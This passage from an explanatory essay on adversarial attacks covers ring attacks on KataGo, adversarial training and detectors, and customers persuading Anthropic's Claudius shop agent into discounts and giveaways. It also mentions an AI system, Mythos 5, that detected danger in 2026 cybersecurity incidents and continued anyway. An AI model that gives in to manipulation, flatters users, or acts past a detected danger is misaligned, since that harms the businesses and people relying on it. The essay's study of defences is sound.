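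Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, another superhuman program. Without retraining, the computer attacker won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against the program ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player this weak should almost never beat a superhuman program. Keeping a system's inner workings secret therefore gives limited protection, since an attacker can develop a method on a public system and try it on a private one.

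A match in July 2026 shows how different such a method is from ordinary skill. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start, according to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Guancha. In the deciding game he avoided fights and secured territory. He needed the two extra stones to win by normal play, whereas Pelrine could give KataGo nine and still win. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* describes Shin as the first human to defeat KataGo, which overlooks Pelrine's wins.

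### Training on the attacks

To defend against these attacks, Wu has started a small share of KataGo's training games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions with rings since December 2022. This soon protected KataGo from the original attacker, which lost all 50 games against one of the retrained versions. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against retrained versions, it won 47 percent of games against that version at 4,096 positions per move. It still used rings, but in a slightly different way.

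Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested more thorough defences. In one, they trained KataGo over nine rounds. In each round, an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then learned to resist it. In another, they trained a new Go program that used a vision transformer, a different type of neural network that does not depend on passing information between neighbouring points. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

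| Defended program | Positions examined per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with further such training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attackers in the table used rings. The transformer's defeat counts against part of Wu's explanation, because the transformer lacks KataGo's local message-passing and still misjudged rings. Tseng and colleagues instead suspect self-play, because a program that only plays an equally strong opponent that reasons the same way may never explore such positions.

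Another attacker beat the December 2023 version in 91 percent of games without using rings, even when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. It set up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones for nothing. KataGo apparently played as if it could take one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbade the recapture. KataGo's input includes which moves this rule forbids, but the rule seldom matters in ordinary play, and the program had evidently not learned to account for it here. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that Pelrine learned this attack too.

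The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, a new attacker won 81 percent of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move but only 4 percent when it examined 4,096. Each defence also worked well against the attacks KataGo had already faced. The difficulty was finding enough attacks to train on. Over the nine rounds, looking for attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

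In an interview published by Go Magic in March 2026, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu reports that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to misjudge. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved. Rings can differ in size, in how many liberties each group has, and in how many groups are fighting at once, and some rare combination will still defeat the network.

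Adversarial training needs extra care in games where players can gain by cooperating, because an attacker that only wants its partner to score badly can refuse to do its share of the work. In one game in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), such an attacker collected no coins, and every partner scored zero. A partner can't learn anything useful from this because no policy would have done better. The researchers instead required attackers to play in a way that would make sense with some possible partner. These attackers found real weaknesses, and policies that trained against them became more robust. People face a similar problem in learning whom to trust. Someone who learned only from partners who sabotage every joint effort would conclude that cooperation is hopeless, but a good rule has to distinguish exploiters from people worth working with.

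### Noticing that something is odd

A policy that can't learn every attack in advance might still detect that an input is unfamiliar and respond cautiously, but KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning would be useless for this. In the games it lost to the ring attack, its estimate was typically above 99 percent for most of the game, and often changed only one move before it lost the ring. Similarly, five repaid loans make the trickster's neighbour most confident just before the sixth loan.

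A separate detector might do better. When Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a ring and one without, a few parts of KataGo's network responded very differently. A detector could watch those parts, but it would be looking for rings, which the researchers already knew about, and would probably miss the attack with the two stones.

False alarms also limit what a detector can achieve. Suppose it flags 99 percent of attacks and 1 percent of ordinary inputs, and one input in 10,000 is an attack. Among a million inputs, it will flag 99 of the 100 attacks and almost 10,000 harmless inputs, so only about 1 percent of alarms are real. If responding cautiously to a harmless input costs $1, the detector is worth using only if an attack costs more than about $100. The detector will also catch fewer than 99 percent of attacks once attackers test their inputs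 against it and keep the ones it misses.

Detecting the danger is also not enough if the policy continues anyway, as Mythos 5 did in the replays of the 2026 cybersecurity incidents.

A system can sometimes act cautiously without detecting that its situation is unusual. Wang and colleagues protected KataGo from the passing trick with a fixed rule that forbade it to pass until passing could no longer change the result. With this rule in place, the attacker that had won 99.9 percent of its games lost all 1,000. The rule weakened KataGo only slightly, since the restricted version still won about 46 percent of games against the unrestricted one. It worked because the researchers knew which act was dangerous and KataGo could always do something else with little disadvantage. They had no similar rule for rings, because a player can't avoid connecting stones.

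Thinking longer is another form of caution, but it helps little if the judgement that guides it contains the same mistake. When KataGo examined a million positions per move, the ring attacker's success rate fell to 82 percent. At ten million positions it was still 72 percent, and that much search takes more than an hour per move even on an expensive home computer.

### A shopkeeper that could not say no

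Go players expect their opponents to exploit mistakes, but a shop assistant mostly meets people who want to buy something, and being helpful to them is usually good for business. In 2025, Anthropic let a version of Claude, called Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how customers used the workplace chat to talk Claudius into issuing many discount codes. Claudius then let many other people use those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, from a bag of crisps to a cube of tungsten, an expensive metal.

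The customers needed no technical skill or access to the model's inner workings. They could simply keep asking until something worked. One successful request could also benefit many other customers, because the discounts spread.

Claudius lost some money without being tricked. Willison quotes Anthropic's finding that it priced metal cubes below cost because it quoted prices without doing any research. But according to *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's later account of the experiment, mischievous employees also goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. As an example of Claudius's failure to learn reliably from its mistakes, Anthropic cites an exchange in which an employee asked why it offered a 25 percent discount to Anthropic staff when they made up 99 percent of its customers. Claudius agreed that this was an excellent point, which was another way of being accommodating.

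The safety training that teaches language models to refuse harmful requests can also fail on unusual requests.

### Limiting what one failure can cost

If a shop's payment system lets the assistant give away no more than $50 a day, no customer can get more than that in a day, however persuasive they are. Unlike adversarial training, this limit works against tricks nobody has thought of yet.

However, the limit must apply to the total loss. A limit of $5 per customer would still allow a loss of $500 if 100 people learned the same trick, and Claudius's customers did share their discounts. Customers must also be unable to talk to the system that enforces the limit, or they will ask it for an exception.

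In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic added a manager, an AI agent named Seymour Cash, to set business goals and approve strategies. According to The Decoder, discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half, although the results were mixed overall. This is useful evidence that supervision can reduce losses, but Anthropic also made other changes between the phases, so the figures do not isolate the manager's effect. A manager that is a language model may also give in to the same kind of persuasion. A fixed spending limit would be cruder, but customers would find it harder to talk their way past it.

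Limits also have drawbacks. A shop with a $50 limit will sometimes turn down a profitable bulk discount. In other cases, no useful limit exists. A Go player who loses a large ring of stones has usually lost the game, and an AI agent that uploads malicious software can't take back the copies other people have installed.

A limit also makes attackers less likely to search for tricks, because they have less to gain. Suppose finding a reliable trick takes $10,000 worth of work, each success brings in $5, and the shop notices after 100 successes. The attacker earns $500 and loses $9,500 overall. Someone who only wanted money would give up, but someone who enjoys the challenge might not, and Anthropic's employees were evidently enjoying it.

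### When attacks become part of normal life

Other adversaries copy attacks that work. As these attacks become common, they enter the shaping distribution, and selection, learning or retraining begins to act on the policy's response to them. Within months of the attack on KataGo being discovered, ring positions went from appearing in fewer than one game in a thousand to being a regular part of its training.

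This can produce a better rule if one manageable distinction covers all versions of the trick. The ban on early passing was such a rule. After a short explanation, human Go players can also learn to protect rings, large or small, in any corner. According to Wu, people often grasp the idea after a few examples, whereas neural networks seem to need examples of nearly every variation.

If the learner only learns to counter specific variations of an attack, the attacker can keep switching to new ones. One participant in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* imagines a program that can't recognize rings in general. It learns to avoid them in the top left corner, so the attacker builds them in the top right. The program then learns to avoid those but forgets about the top left, and the cycle continues around the board indefinitely.

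The nine rounds that Tseng and colleagues ran went somewhat better than this. The final version of KataGo could still beat all the earlier attackers, because its training data included games from every earlier round. The contest continued because attackers kept finding new kinds of rings. Such a contest may still end in practice if each new attack is harder to find than the last. Wang and colleagues found that beating a retrained KataGo took more computing power for each percentage point of success than beating the original. They think that with much more training of this kind, finding attacks might take too much computing power to be practical.

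Even a learner that can recognize every attack may not always check for one. Suppose a shopkeeper can detect any fraudulent payment by checking it, each check costs 50 cents, and each undetected fraud costs $50. Checking is worthwhile only if more than one payment in 100 is fraudulent. As in the earlier mixture of trustworthy people and cheats, fraud may settle at a steady level, here near 1 percent, or it may keep rising and falling. It won't disappear as long as checking costs something and shopkeepers respond to how much fraud they see.

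Bees and orchids may be in a similar state. A male bee loses little when he mistakes a flower for a female, and as long as such flowers are rare compared with real females, males that examine every female closely will do worse than males that don't. An orchid that relies on these males for pollination leaves no seeds if it fools none of them. Selection therefore acts more strongly on the orchid's disguise than on the bee's ability to detect it.
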